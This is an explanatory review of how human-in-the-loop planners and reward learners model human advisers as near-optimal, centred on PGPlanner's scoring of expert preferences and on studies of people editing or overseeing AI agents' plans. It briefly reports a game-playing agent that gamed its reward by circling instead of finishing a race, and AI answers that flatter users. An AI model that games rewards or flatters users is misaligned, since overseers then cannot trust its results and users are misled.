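# Assuming human overseers are near-optimal, and how to weight experts who are not

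## What it means to assume a near-optimal human

Human-in-the-loop systems are computer programs that plan or learn with help from a person. *Preference-Guided Planning* (Das, Doppa and colleagues, 2018) introduces one such planner and states that it takes human preferences to be "close to optimal", as many human-in-the-loop systems do. In the paper's example, a builder helps the program plan a house. The program splits the job into foundation, walls and roof, then splits the foundation into digging, laying reinforcement bars and pouring concrete. When several ways of doing a step look about equally good, it asks the builder, who can answer about one step (dig deeper than ten feet) or about the whole foundation (make it a third of the height of the house).

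The near-optimality assumption is that a person's guidance is the best available, or departs from the best only through small random errors. Different papers call this person a teacher, annotator, trainer or overseer. Here, "expert" means anyone whose guidance a system uses, skilled or not. Researchers build the assumption into their systems in three main ways.

The strictest version of the assumption is that the human is always right. Each choice then becomes a hard constraint that whatever the expert picked is worth at least as much as everything the expert passed over, and one mistaken choice is enough to rule out the options' true values. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes a 2018 method by Ibarz and colleagues that treated recorded human behaviour as always preferable to the machine's own. Work that recovers goals from demonstrations typically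 makes the same assumption, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026).

An expert can also give advice as a rule for the program to follow. For example, an expert helping a program rearrange toy blocks might tell it to clear a block by moving whatever is on top onto the table, if there is space. The program then applies the rule wherever its condition holds, so the expert has to repeat much less, but a bad rule affects all of those cases too. A planner can weigh such rules against its own cost estimates, as the one by Das and colleagues does, but the rule doesn't indicate how likely the expert is to be wrong.

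The third version does carry one. A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses better options more often than worse ones, with errors rarer as the gap in value grows. For two options i and j, whose values to the expert are U(i) and U(j), the model is:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(i) − U(j))))

The rationality parameter β, which is zero or greater, measures how reliably the expert picks the better option. If option i is worth 2 more than option j, an expert with β = 1 picks i about 88% of the time, because 1/(1 + exp(−2)) is about 0.88. At β = 0.2 the expert picks i 60% of the time, and at β = 0, 50%. If the gap widens to 6, the expert with β = 0.2 picks i 77% of the time. As β grows without limit, the model approaches one in which the expert is always right.

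*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the Boltzmann formula by assuming we know only how far, on average, the value of an expert's choices falls short of the best. Of the distributions consistent with that knowledge, the Boltzmann distribution has the maximum entropy, which means it adds the least further information. A bigger shortfall means a lower β.

β has no natural unit. Only its product with the gap enters the formula, so an expert with β = 0.2 facing a gap of 10 behaves exactly like one with β = 1 facing a gap of 2. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, prove that a system can estimate β from an expert's answers only up to a scale factor, unless it already knows the gap. They also observe that almost all deployed systems assume a single teacher with fixed noise, although in the projects they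 cite annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

A wrong β does little damage when it is wrong by the same factor for every comparison. If it is five times too high, the inferred gaps between options all shrink to a fifth of their size, but the order of the options doesn't change. The error does more damage when reliability varies between experts or kinds of question and a single β is used for all of them. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) studied systems that combine several types of feedback and found that overestimating β is particularly harmful.

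### Reward functions and how systems learn them

The values in the formula come from a reward function, a rule that scores how good each outcome is. Here it represents what people want. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulate a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee over a cluttered table. Its reward is a weighted sum of features: distance from a laptop, height above the table, distance from the person, and how upright the cup stays. Writing such a rule by hand is difficult, and a program can satisfy a bad one in ways nobody wanted. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It scored highly by crashing round in circles and never finished the course.

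Reward inference works the other way, from people's actions or choices back to a reward function. The evidence can be a demonstration, a comparison, or a person pushing a robot's arm or switching it off. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so whatever it was about to do probably had a low reward. The calculation is ordinary Bayesian updating. Suppose a system starts at even odds between two reward functions, one on which i is worth 2 more than j and one on which j is worth 2 more than i, and the expert picks i. The probability of the first reward function rises to 88% if β is 1 and to 60% if β is 0.2, and it stays at 50% if β is 0. Three such answers bring it to 99.8% at β = 1, but only to 77% at β = 0.2. So β also determines how much weight the system gives the expert's answers, and if β is set too high, the system becomes overconfident in its conclusions.

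Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a system on a reward function learned from people's comparisons of pairs of behaviours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled this method up to Atari games and simulated robots. A person watches pairs of clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and marks the better one. A neural network adjusts its reward estimates to predict those choices, while the program trains to earn more of the predicted reward. These steps all run at the same time. Contractors spent between 30 minutes and 5 hours on each task. The researchers fitted the rewards with the formula above (β fixed at 1), but added a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when the difference is obvious. This caps the predicted chance that the person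 picks the better clip at 95%. Language-model training now uses the same kind of comparison, with whole answers in place of clips.

### Why researchers make the assumption

Engineers often have no independent standard to check the human against. If they already had the right reward function, they would not need the expert. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) describe the same problem for evaluation in *B-Pref*, a set of test tasks for preference-based reinforcement learning. Researchers cannot score a system directly against a real person's true reward function because nobody has access to it.

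Armstrong and Mindermann proved that nobody can infer both a person's goals and their errors from their behaviour without a further assumption. The most convenient assumption is that the person acts near-optimally.

The near-optimal assumption is convenient partly because it keeps the mathematics simple. If the expert is always right and the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison cuts the space of possible reward functions in half along a flat boundary. If the expert is Boltzmann-rational, fitting the weights amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features, a familiar statistical procedure, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A more detailed model of the human takes much more computation. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) inferred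 a person's preferences together with their beliefs, impatience, awareness of that impatience and noise level. They enumerated combinations of these on a grid, for a walker choosing among a handful of restaurants.

The assumption also appears in how researchers run experiments. Real people are slow and expensive, so many studies use simulated experts, and in some the authors play the expert themselves, as Das and colleagues did. Before *B-Pref*, researchers tested well-known methods with a simulated teacher that always prefers the clip with the higher reward. Such a test cannot show what happens when the expert is wrong. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that on some easy tasks its comparison methods did better with scripted teachers than with real ones.

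Several methods for teaching robots treat a person's corrections as near-optimal demonstrations. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Q-OIL* with a small pilot in which eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and took over when they saw fit. The researchers scored each correction against a reference policy trained for the task. The corrections were worse than the reference policy and worse than ordinary human demonstrations. The researchers attribute some of the mismatch to people steering towards a different workable solution rather than to error, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot was learning to grasp it from the right. The choice of simulated human also affected which learning methods looked best. Six algorithms ranked in the same order with a simulated human that steps in when progress stalls as they did with real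 people, but the rankings agreed less well with one that reacts to single bad actions.

### Four ways of falling short

Random error is the mildest way an overseer can fall short of optimal. An overseer might press the wrong key or misjudge two clips of nearly equal quality. These mistakes have no consistent direction, so they average out over many answers. If experts are right 60% of the time on some comparison and err independently, the majority of 101 answers is right about 98% of the time. But few projects can collect that many answers to one question. When Lee and colleagues flipped a random 10% of a simulated teacher's answers, the two leading methods they tested often performed poorly.

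Systematic bias pushes errors in the same direction each time. If the 60% above were 40%, the majority of 101 answers would be wrong about 98% of the time, and more data would only make the system more confident in the wrong answer. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A system that assumes the person is pursuing what they want, with some random error, will conclude that they want to smoke.

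People who rate AI models show biases of this sort. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments on advice about personal conflicts, with 1,604 participants in total. Participants rated flattering, affirming answers about 9% higher in quality than answers that did not simply take the user's side. The flattering answers also left them more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the conflict. Annotators also tend to choose the longer of two responses, according to evidence collected in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026).

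It is debatable how badly this affects a Boltzmann model. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* found that a model with a learned β can approximate many known biases, and that this improves reward inference. A low β makes a system give less weight to biased answers. But the formula never gives the better of two options less than a 50% chance, so when people reliably prefer the worse option, no β lets the system infer from their answers that the other one is better.

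An expert may also lack knowledge about part of a task. In another example from Evans and colleagues, a person sets out for a noodle shop without knowing that it has closed. The trip is good evidence that they like noodles, but a system that assumes full knowledge has to explain it some other way. A person who lacks knowledge in one area can still judge well in others. Crowdworkers can label the sentiment of a sentence quite reliably in aggregate, yet *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that they agreed poorly with trained experts on how empathic a message was, with a median agreement of 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The crowdworkers' ratings were also consistently too generous, so their ignorance had produced a bias, and the two categories overlap.

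Inattention has much the same effect. In Merker and colleagues' coffee example, the person teaching the robot is careful around the laptop but pays little attention to how close the cup comes to the human. A single β for the whole task would not distinguish the careful teaching from the careless, so the researchers give each feature its own β.

Finally, people may want different things. Two annotators who disagree about whether a joke is offensive may both be reporting their views accurately, and *Counting on Consensus* (2026) notes that disagreement on such subjects may reflect genuine diversity. In that case there is no correct answer for a better β to recover. It can be hard to tell from the labels alone whether annotators hold different views or have made errors. *Whose Gold?* (2026) describes the field's implicit model of annotators as "noisy instruments measuring a single underlying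 quantity", and reports large disagreements between crowdworkers and screened experts on individual items. The crowdworkers may have known less or cared about different things. Swapping one group's labels for the other's did not change the ranking of the tested models.

Most work on weighting experts sets this possibility aside and assumes shared values, as do most of the cases in the following sections. Freedman and colleagues explicitly assume that teachers share one utility function but differ in how reliably they report it and how much it costs to ask them. They leave the question of how to combine different values to social choice theory, the study of how groups make collective decisions.

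## A planner that asks an expert and believes the answer

Das and colleagues call their program PGPlanner, short for preference-guided planner. It is a hierarchical task network planner, which means it keeps splitting a job into smaller tasks, as in the house example, until every task is a single action.

The people who set up such a planner write methods, which are the permitted ways of splitting each task. A method specifies the task it splits, the conditions under which the planner may use it, and the resulting sub-tasks. The house in the paper has one method for the foundation, but a builder might add another that drives piles into soft ground. When the planner reaches a task that is a single action, it adds the action to the plan and updates its record of the world's state. For any other task, it must pick a method, and each pick leads to different choices further down. Planning is computationally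 hard even in its basic form, so no planner can examine every combination on a large problem, but advice from someone who knows the job can reduce the search.

Some earlier hierarchical planners also used a person's preferences, but for another purpose. *On Planning with Preferences in HTN* (Sohrabi and McIlraith, 2009) describes a planner that takes the user's preferences and provably finds the plan that satisfies them best. Those preferences define a good plan, so the planner has no other standard for judging them wrong. PGPlanner instead looks for a low-cost plan, which in the tests meant a short one, and uses the expert's preferences as hints about where to find it. These hints can be wrong, because an expert can sincerely prefer a method that leads to a long plan.

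### How the planner scores methods and when it asks

When several methods fit a task, PGPlanner tries each one out in simulation for a fixed number of steps. This is called a rollout. It then notes the length of the plan so far (L) and how many of the goal's conditions remain unsatisfied (D). A third number, A, comes from the expert. It is the number of stored preferences in favour of the method minus the number against it, counting only those that apply in the current state. The score of a method is:

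score = 1/D + 1/L + A

The planner turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The formula has the same form as the Boltzmann model of a person's choices, but here it expresses how strongly the planner favours each method and includes no estimate of the expert's reliability.

Next the planner computes the entropy of these probabilities, the sum of p × log(1/p) over the methods. Entropy is zero when one method has all the probability and highest when all methods are equally likely. If the entropy exceeds 0.5, the planner shows the expert the current state and task and asks which methods to prefer or avoid. With two methods and natural logarithms, it asks unless one of them has a probability of about 80% or more. The planner stores the expert's answer, scores the methods again and takes the most probable one.

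The expert answers with an if-then rule and decides how widely it applies. For example, if the task is to clear toy block B, with A on top of it and F on top of A, a single rule for clearing blocks covers moving F and then moving A.

(The score has a different form in the three-page conference version by Das and colleagues, which adds L, D and the inverse of A. Put through the same exponential formula, that score would favour longer plans, so the version above is the more coherent one.)

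### What one wrong answer does

This example was made up for this reference and uses natural logarithms. A planner has two methods for a task. The good one has D = 2 and L = 4, and the bad one has D = 8 and L = 10. The expert's preference, right or wrong, adds 1 to one method's score and subtracts 1 from the other's.

| | Score, good method | Score, bad method | Probability, good method | Entropy |
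|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before advice | 0.75 | 0.225 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| After a wrong preference | −0.25 | 1.225 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| After a right preference | 1.75 | −0.775 | 0.93 | 0.26 |

The planner already favours the good method before it gets advice, but its entropy of 0.66 is over the threshold, so it asks the expert. A wrong answer raises the bad method's probability to 0.81 and lowers the entropy to 0.48, which no longer counts as uncertain. A right answer would have left the planner's choice unchanged, so asking could only do harm in this case. Where the rollouts favour the wrong method, a good answer can correct the choice.

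Das and colleagues do not state the base of their logarithm. In base 2, the entropy after the wrong answer would be 0.69, still above the threshold. That would not change this choice, because the algorithm queries the expert at most once each time it evaluates a task and then goes ahead.

A wrong rule matters more at later tasks because it stays in the planner's store and nothing in the algorithm removes it. If the planner later meets the same kind of task with the same two estimates, the wrong rule already applies and entropy starts at 0.48, so the planner never asks the expert the question that might have prompted a correction. Wrong rules with broader conditions prevent more of these questions.

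None of this depends on a lucky choice of numbers. D and L are whole numbers, so as long as both are at least 1, the two fractions add up to no more than 2, and the gap between two methods is always smaller than 2. A preference for one method and against the other shifts the gap by exactly 2. So if no other rule applies, a single preference of this kind always puts the expert's choice ahead, however bad the rollout made it look. (If the simulation reaches the goal, D is zero and 1/D has no value. The paper doesn't say what happens then.)

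The rollouts have even less influence far from the goal. If one method has D = 20 and L = 50 and another has D = 40 and L = 100, the first is twice as good on both measures, yet the planner gives it a probability of only 51%. One wrong preference then raises the second method's probability to 88%.

The size of the shift also implies a fixed level of expert reliability. Adding 1 to one score and subtracting 1 from the other multiplies the odds between the two methods by e², or about 7.4. Under Bayes' rule, that is the right adjustment for an expert who picks the better of two methods 88% of the time, but PGPlanner uses it for every expert on every sub-task. For an expert who is right only 60% of the time, Bayes' rule would multiply the odds by 1.5, and in the example above the good method would stay ahead at 53% even after the wrong answer.

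### What backtracking repairs

PGPlanner can undo some bad choices. If a method leads to an action the planner cannot carry out, the planner backtracks and tries the method with the next highest probability. Methods the expert advised against therefore remain available, so bad advice cannot stop the planner from eventually finding a plan if one exists. Bad advice can still use up the time allowed for the search.

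But the planner backtracks only when a method fails. It returns the first valid plan it finds, so if the expert recommends a method that works but takes forty actions where ten would do, the planner never looks for the shorter plan. In the house example, it would backtrack if the expert's advice made the walls impossible to build, but it would accept advice to dig the foundation three times deeper than necessary.

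The planner also keeps the rule behind the failed choice. Backtracking drops a method at only one place in the search, so the next time the rule's conditions hold, the rule adds its point to the same method again.

### The case for advice over simulation

Das and colleagues argue mathematically that preferences improve on rollouts alone. They compare three sets of probabilities over the methods: the optimal one (p°), the one from rollouts (pR) and the one after advice (pA). Their yardstick is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. Subtracting the advised planner's distance from the optimum from the rollout planner's distance gives:

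difference = Σ p°(m) × ln(pA(m) / pR(m))

A positive difference means that the advice brought the planner closer to the optimum. According to the paper, this happens when the preferences move the probabilities towards the optimal ones, which nearly restates the conclusion. When the preferences move them away, the difference is negative.

In the earlier example, wrong advice hurts much more than right advice helps. Suppose that the optimal planner always takes the good method. Right advice raises that method's probability from 0.63 to 0.93, a gain of 0.39, while wrong advice lowers it to 0.19, a loss of 1.22. By this measure, the expert has to be right about 76% of the time for advice to help on average. Other values of D and L would give a different figure, but there is a break-even point whenever advice can be wrong, and the planner cannot tell whether an expert is above or below it.

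The paper also argues for asking early, and this argument has the same weakness. It starts from a known bound on how errors add up over a sequence of decisions and concludes that the difference in cost between asking at step i and at a later step j is Δ(j − i), where Δ is the expected change in error that the advice brings. Asking early is therefore better if the advice reduces error, because more of the plan benefits, but worse if the advice increases error, because more steps are harmed. The derivation is also loose, because the bound is only an upper limit on cost, and the difference between two upper limits need not equal the difference between the two costs.

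### When pieces of advice conflict

The paper notes that its formulation allows two rules to recommend opposite methods for the same task. The planner resolves such conflicts by counting rules, so two rules for a method and one against give A = 1, regardless of who supplied them or how sure they were. A structural engineer's rule about foundations counts as much as one from someone who has only fitted kitchens, and an expert who states one opinion as three overlapping rules gets three votes.

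A tie gives A = 0, the same value as when nobody has said anything, even though a disagreement between two good experts is informative. The natural fix would be to give more reliable experts larger votes. The theory of weighted voting covers how large those votes should be, but the planner would first need some measure of reliability.

### Tests with the authors as experts

Das and colleagues tested PGPlanner on 190 problems from 12 domains, including the card game Freecell, the Towers of Hanoi and a version of the toy-block task with real blocks and sensors. They set a ten-minute time limit and compared PGPlanner with the same kind of planner when it had no preferences, when it received all preferences in advance, and when it asked questions at random moments.

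PGPlanner solved the largest share of problems in every domain, and its plans were the shortest on average for the problems that all four approaches solved. Advance advice beat random questions in 9 of the 12 domains, so PGPlanner's benefit came from asking at the right moments, not just from asking during planning. In the six domains where the paper plots results against the number of preferences, PGPlanner did better than advance advice given the same number of preferences.

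The planner had received 80% of its preferences by the time it was 60% of the way down the levels of tasks. The preferences it asked for changed its decision in 86.88% of the cases where they applied, compared with 77.17% for preferences given in advance. The gap was widest in Freecell (about 92% against 71%) and only one percentage point in three of the domains. These figures support the claim that people give more relevant advice when they can see the situation. They don't measure whether the advice was good, since a wrong preference changes decisions as easily as a right one. In Freecell, one preference given in advance (finish a card immediately if possible) changed only a few decisions but still led to shorter plans.

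The experts in all these tests were the researchers themselves, and the person giving the preferences had also designed the experiments. They took some care to be fair to the competing approach. For example, they saved the preferences they had given in answer to PGPlanner's questions and supplied the same ones in advance to see how they affected decisions. This guards against giving that approach weaker advice, but it leaves the near-optimality assumption untested, because all the advice came from people who understood both the puzzles and the planner. Das and colleagues left user studies to future work, and other researchers have since observed ordinary people working with planners.

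Even these experts made mistakes. In two problems from Depots, a standard planning domain, advance preferences that did apply led to much longer plans. The planner found a valid plan and stopped, which is the failure that backtracking cannot repair. The paper mentions these problems to explain an unusually large difference in average plan length, and they are its only evidence about the effect of bad advice. Nobody gave PGPlanner deliberately wrong answers to see how its performance fell.

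### Why the planner cannot weigh the advice

The paper lists as a contribution that the framework can trade off "a sub-optimal expert and a complex plan space". But its discussion section says that the planner assumes near-optimal preferences, and its conclusion adds that it "does not validate the preferences, but rather assumes the user is an expert". The three-page version includes both the claim about sub-optimal experts and the statement from the conclusion.

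The two can be reconciled only if "trade off" means very little. Preferences are soft in that they add to a score and do not forbid anything, so an opposing rule can cancel them and a dead end can override them. But the weight of advice relative to rollout is fixed so high that one clear preference always outweighs the rollout. A planner that traded off advice against rollout would have to give advice less weight when the expert is weaker.

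Das and colleagues explain why they did not do this by pointing to systems that learn from demonstrations or labelled data, which can weigh the expert's preferences against that data. In *Active Advice Seeking for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Odom and Natarajan (2016) describe one such program, which learns a reward function from both demonstrations and advice. They expected demonstrators to make systematic errors, like a driver who rolls through one stop sign and probably rolls through most of them. The program finds groups of similar situations where it is uncertain and asks an adviser what to do there. It gives agreement with the demonstrations a weight of 1,000 and agreement with the advice a weight of 500.

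*Human-Guided Learning for Probabilistic Logic Models* makes the trade-off easier to see. Its program learns to predict whether statements are true from labelled examples and expert rules. At each step, it adjusts its prediction for an example by:

(1 − α) × (label − predicted probability) + α × (rules for − rules against)

The second bracket is the same count of preferences that PGPlanner uses, but PGPlanner lacks the first. Suppose a true example is correctly labeled 1, but one rule wrongly classifies it as false. With α = 0.25, the two terms cancel when the predicted probability reaches two thirds, so the data keep the program's prediction correct despite the bad rule. In a driving simulator where the demonstrator often chose badly, advice to stay in lane unless there was a car ahead raised accuracy from 52.5% to 96.0%.

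That result shows good advice correcting bad data. Examples of good data correcting bad advice are harder to find in this line of work. Odom and Natarajan assumed in their experiments that the adviser was always right. When they deliberately put situations into the wrong groups, so that advice was applied where it didn't belong, performance fell. *Human-Guided Learning for Probabilistic Logic Models* treats all advice as equal and leaves noisy advice to later study.

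*Human-Guided Learning of Column Networks* (2019), a later paper by some of the same researchers, did test bad advice. They trained a neural network on data and expert rules, flipped the labels the rules recommended, and found that the network still performed well as long as the weight on advice was at most 0.5, compared with the weight of 1 they had used for good advice. So the data can protect a system from a bad expert, but only if whoever sets the weight already suspects that the expert may be bad. According to the paper, if the data are noisy as well, the system cannot learn the concept at all.

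PGPlanner starts each problem without demonstrations or labelled examples. It can check the expert's advice only against its own rollout, a short simulation followed by a crude count of unmet goals. When the two disagree, either might be wrong. Das and colleagues say that an explicit trade-off would not be sufficient here and leave the question for deeper investigation.

Adding a weight to A would be easy, but choosing its value would be hard. With labelled data, engineers can hold back some examples, try several weights and keep the one that predicts best. A planner that stops at its first valid plan doesn't test what a different answer from the expert would have led to. It could solve a set of practice problems with and without each expert's rules and compare the lengths of the plans, which is roughly what the researchers did by hand in their tests. That would give a usable estimate of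 the expert's competence, perhaps a separate one for each type of task, but it would take up much of the time that the advice was meant to save.

### The open problem and what came after it

The paper ends its discussion by suggesting that future work could ask different experts "based on their expertise level on certain sub-tasks". It calls this interesting and challenging but doesn't develop the idea. The hierarchy would make such a scheme easy to describe, since each question already comes with the name of a task. The planner could send questions about foundations to one person and questions about roofs to another, but it would still need information about what each person is good at.

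Some of the same researchers returned to parts of this problem in *Few-Shot Induction of Generalized Logical Concepts via Human Guidance* (Das, Ramanan and colleagues, 2020). They built a program that learns a concept, such as an L-shaped structure made from a row and a tower of blocks, from a single example. The program asks a person which of several possible constraints is most useful. This time the advisers were not the authors, and nobody tried to ensure that their advice was optimal. As an independent check, the program also works out how to build both the original example and its current version of the concept, and penalises the concept if the two plans differ. With one example per concept, precision on the block structures was 0.85, against 0.35 for a standard learner without these additions.

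The researchers credit that check with making the program robust to bad advice, helped by its offering people only logically valid options. They did not test this by varying the advisers' expertise, and all the advisers came from one pool of people at a similar level. Competence may still have depended on the subject. The program needed about 13 questions per concept in chemistry and between 5 and 6 for block structures, and the researchers attribute the difference partly to how well people understood school chemistry.

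*Human-guided Collaborative Problem Solving* (Kokel, Das and colleagues, 2022) combined this learner with a hierarchical planner in Minecraft. A person describes a structure in ordinary English, and the program builds it, asking for any missing details such as the height of a tower. The person can also tell it to undo a step if they notice a mistake. Four years after PGPlanner, the paper still listed an evaluation that allowed for human errors as future work.

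*Learning safe behaviour via justified human preferences and hypothetical queries* also explicitly assumes that trainers answer correctly. Its authors consider this reasonable for a simple island-navigation task, where people can easily recognise danger, but they expect more human error, and possibly worse learning, in tasks such as flying a helicopter.

Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, distinguish systems in which a person decides with a machine's help from those in which the machine decides and people advise it. PGPlanner, which Sriraam Natarajan co-authored, is of the second kind. The paper argues that such systems need to model the credibility of their human experts, because experts have biases and an adversary could deliberately give incorrect advice. It is a position piece and doesn't offer a method.

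*Reliable Fusion of Conflicting Experts* (Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues, 2026), which Natarajan also co-wrote, does offer one. The system combines answers from several experts, weighting each expert by a credibility estimate that can change from one input to the next. It made better predictions than the individual experts and than combinations with fixed rules. This is close to what the 2018 paper called for, except that the experts are language models answering multiple-choice questions, where researchers can check the answers against a key.

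## What happens when ordinary users edit a machine's plan

PGPlanner's only advisers were the people who built it. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave a similar job to crowdworkers. They recruited 347 people through Prolific, a website that pays study participants, and analysed the results of 248 of them. Participants worked with an assistant built on the language model GPT-3.5-turbo. It handled six everyday tasks in a simulated environment: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan.

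The assistant first wrote a plan as a numbered list of steps, then turned each main step into a single action, such as buying euros. About half the participants could add, delete, rewrite or split steps before the assistant acted on the plan. Among both those who could edit the plan and those who could not, half approved or corrected every action, and the assistant acted alone for the rest. This produced four groups of 60 to 64 people.

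Three of the six initial plans had a fault. The currency plan put buying euros and selling dollars under one main step. Since the assistant takes only one action per main step, it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. A user could fix this by splitting the step in two, and the tutorial had explained the one-action rule. The credit-card plan lacked a step for looking up the full card number, and the repair plan ended with a step that matched none of the assistant's available actions.

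The researchers rated the edited plans themselves on a five-point scale. A plan scored 1 if it didn't cover the task's requirements, 2 if it covered them but packed two actions into one step, 3 if at least one step called for the wrong action, 4 if details were missing or wrong, and 5 if everything was in place. The scale measures whether this assistant could carry out the plan, so the currency plan scores 2 even though most people would find it sensible.

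### Sound plans got worse

In each pair of figures below, the first is for people who let the assistant act alone and the second is for people who supervised its actions.

| Task | Plan quality, unedited | Plan quality, edited | Correct execution, unedited | Correct execution, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 2.0 | 2.3 / 2.4 | 0% / 0% | 10% / 13% |
| Credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 / 2.9 | 78% / 72% | 66% / 75% |
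| Repair | 3.0 | 2.7 / 2.9 | 44% / 42% | 36% / 52% |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 / 4.8 | 95% / 89% | 75% / 82% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 98% / 91% | 92% / 90% |
| Japan trip | 5.0 | 4.7 / 4.6 | 6% / 23% | 3% / 22% |

Average plan quality was 3.8 without editing and 3.6 and 3.7 with it, a small but statistically significant drop. All three plans that began perfect got worse, partly because a plan that starts at 5 cannot improve. But in the alarm task, the worse plans also led to worse execution. Correct execution fell from 95% to 75% in the unsupervised groups and from 89% to 82% in the supervised ones.

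Editing improved only the currency plan, one of the three flawed plans. Even there, only about 14 of the 121 people who could edit the plan ended up with both transactions done. The repair plan got slightly worse. Across all six tasks, execution was correct 54% and 53% of the time without editing and 47% and 56% with it. These differences were not significant. The figures may make editing look slightly better than it was, because the researchers excluded four people for producing more than three low-quality plans each.

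Participants used the button for deleting a step 394 times, compared with 183 for adding one and 126 for splitting one. Some complained that the plans were far too detailed, so they may have removed details that the assistant needed.

### Most people trusted plans that could not work

The researchers also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Among people who couldn't edit, between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed plan, and between 81% and 97% trusted each perfect one. Averaged over tasks and groups, trust was 87% for both kinds of plan, so it was almost useless for telling whether a plan had a fault. Letting people edit did not make their trust more accurate, but it lowered their confidence in the plans and increased the mental effort they reported.

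He and colleagues suggest that the plans were convincing because they were clearly laid out and covered most of what the task required. One participant mostly left them alone because "they looked fine".

Some of this trust was reasonable. The assistant carried out the unedited credit-card plan correctly more than 70% of the time, even though the plan was flawed. But 80% to 89% of people trusted the currency plan, which always failed when nobody edited it. In the Japan task the plan was sound, but the assistant usually went on to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When users supervised the actions, correct execution rose from 6% to 23% because they could see the wrong itinerary when it came up, though most still missed it.

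Two later experiments also suggest that people fix the faults they can see. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks to do with an AI coding agent. Participants readily noticed when the agent's code failed the supplied tests, but when faulty code passed them, they fixed it in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

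Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge answers from a web-browsing agent. When the answer was wrong, participants who saw a flowchart of the agent's steps judged it correctly 39% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Several accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable. The sample was small, and the tasks differed between displays. Still, a step-by-step plan also describes a process, so it may reassure people in the same way.

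### When editing is worth it

Users can improve a plan only by changing something that is wrong, and every change to something right risks making it worse. Suppose a fraction f of plans are flawed, editing a flawed plan raises the chance of success by g, and editing a sound one lowers it by h. Editing then helps on average when:

f × g > (1 − f) × h

Whether editing is worthwhile depends on whether its gains on flawed plans outweigh its losses on sound ones, and the theory of when a machine should follow an order involves a similar comparison. In the 2025 experiment, among people who also supervised the execution, editing raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points on flawed plans and lowered it by 3 points on sound ones. At those rates, editing is worthwhile if more than about 26% of plans are flawed. Among people who didn't supervise, editing lowered accuracy by 3 points on flawed plans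 and 10 points on sound ones, so it would not have been worthwhile however many plans were flawed. Most of the underlying differences are too small to be statistically reliable, so these numbers only illustrate the trade-off.

### An experiment where users' strategies helped

Users did better in a 2017 experiment in which researchers asked them for general strategies. Kim, Banks and Shah recruited 36 people, mostly students, for *Collaborative Planning with Encoding of Users' High-level Strategies*. Each worked on two problems from an international planning competition, one about flying passengers between cities and one about assigning observations to satellites. A third got simple versions, a third got versions with quantities such as fuel, and a third got versions in which actions take time and can overlap.

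Participants had 30 minutes per problem to write a strategy and a full plan, and spent about six minutes on the strategy. One person suggested that all passengers meet in the same city, and another suggested visiting each city at most once. Two experimenters translated 53 of the 72 strategies into the planner's language and dropped the rest as too vague. The planner then spent up to 30 minutes searching for a low-cost plan, with a penalty for breaking the user's strategy. The researchers excluded this penalty when comparing the final plans' costs.

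| Version | Change in cost, flights | Change in cost, satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | −1.7% | +2.5% |
| With quantities | −13.0% | −15.9% |
| With timing | −11.5% | −9.8% |

The paper reports an average improvement of 12.6%, which matches the mean of the four harder conditions, where the gains were statistically significant. The mean over all six conditions is about 8%. Each condition had only 7 to 11 usable strategies. Results got worse only on the simple satellite problem, and not significantly. The planner had already found an optimal plan there, so users had nothing to fix, as with the alarms.

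These users could contribute more than the crowdworkers could. In five of the six conditions, their own plans had a lower average cost than the planner's, and in the flight problem with fuel the average was less than half the planner's. The division of work also protected the plans, because users supplied a general direction while the software worked out the steps and weighed the strategy against a measured cost. PGPlanner does not weigh advice against cost in this way. Six of the 72 plans that people wrote by hand were invalid, but strategies still helped in such cases because the planner didn't copy the arithmetic mistakes.

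Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes users are capable planners with sound strategies. They gave the planner some impossible strategies, which it correctly rejected. Strategies that are possible but wasteful are a harder test, and the researchers leave weighting each strategy by its usefulness to future work.

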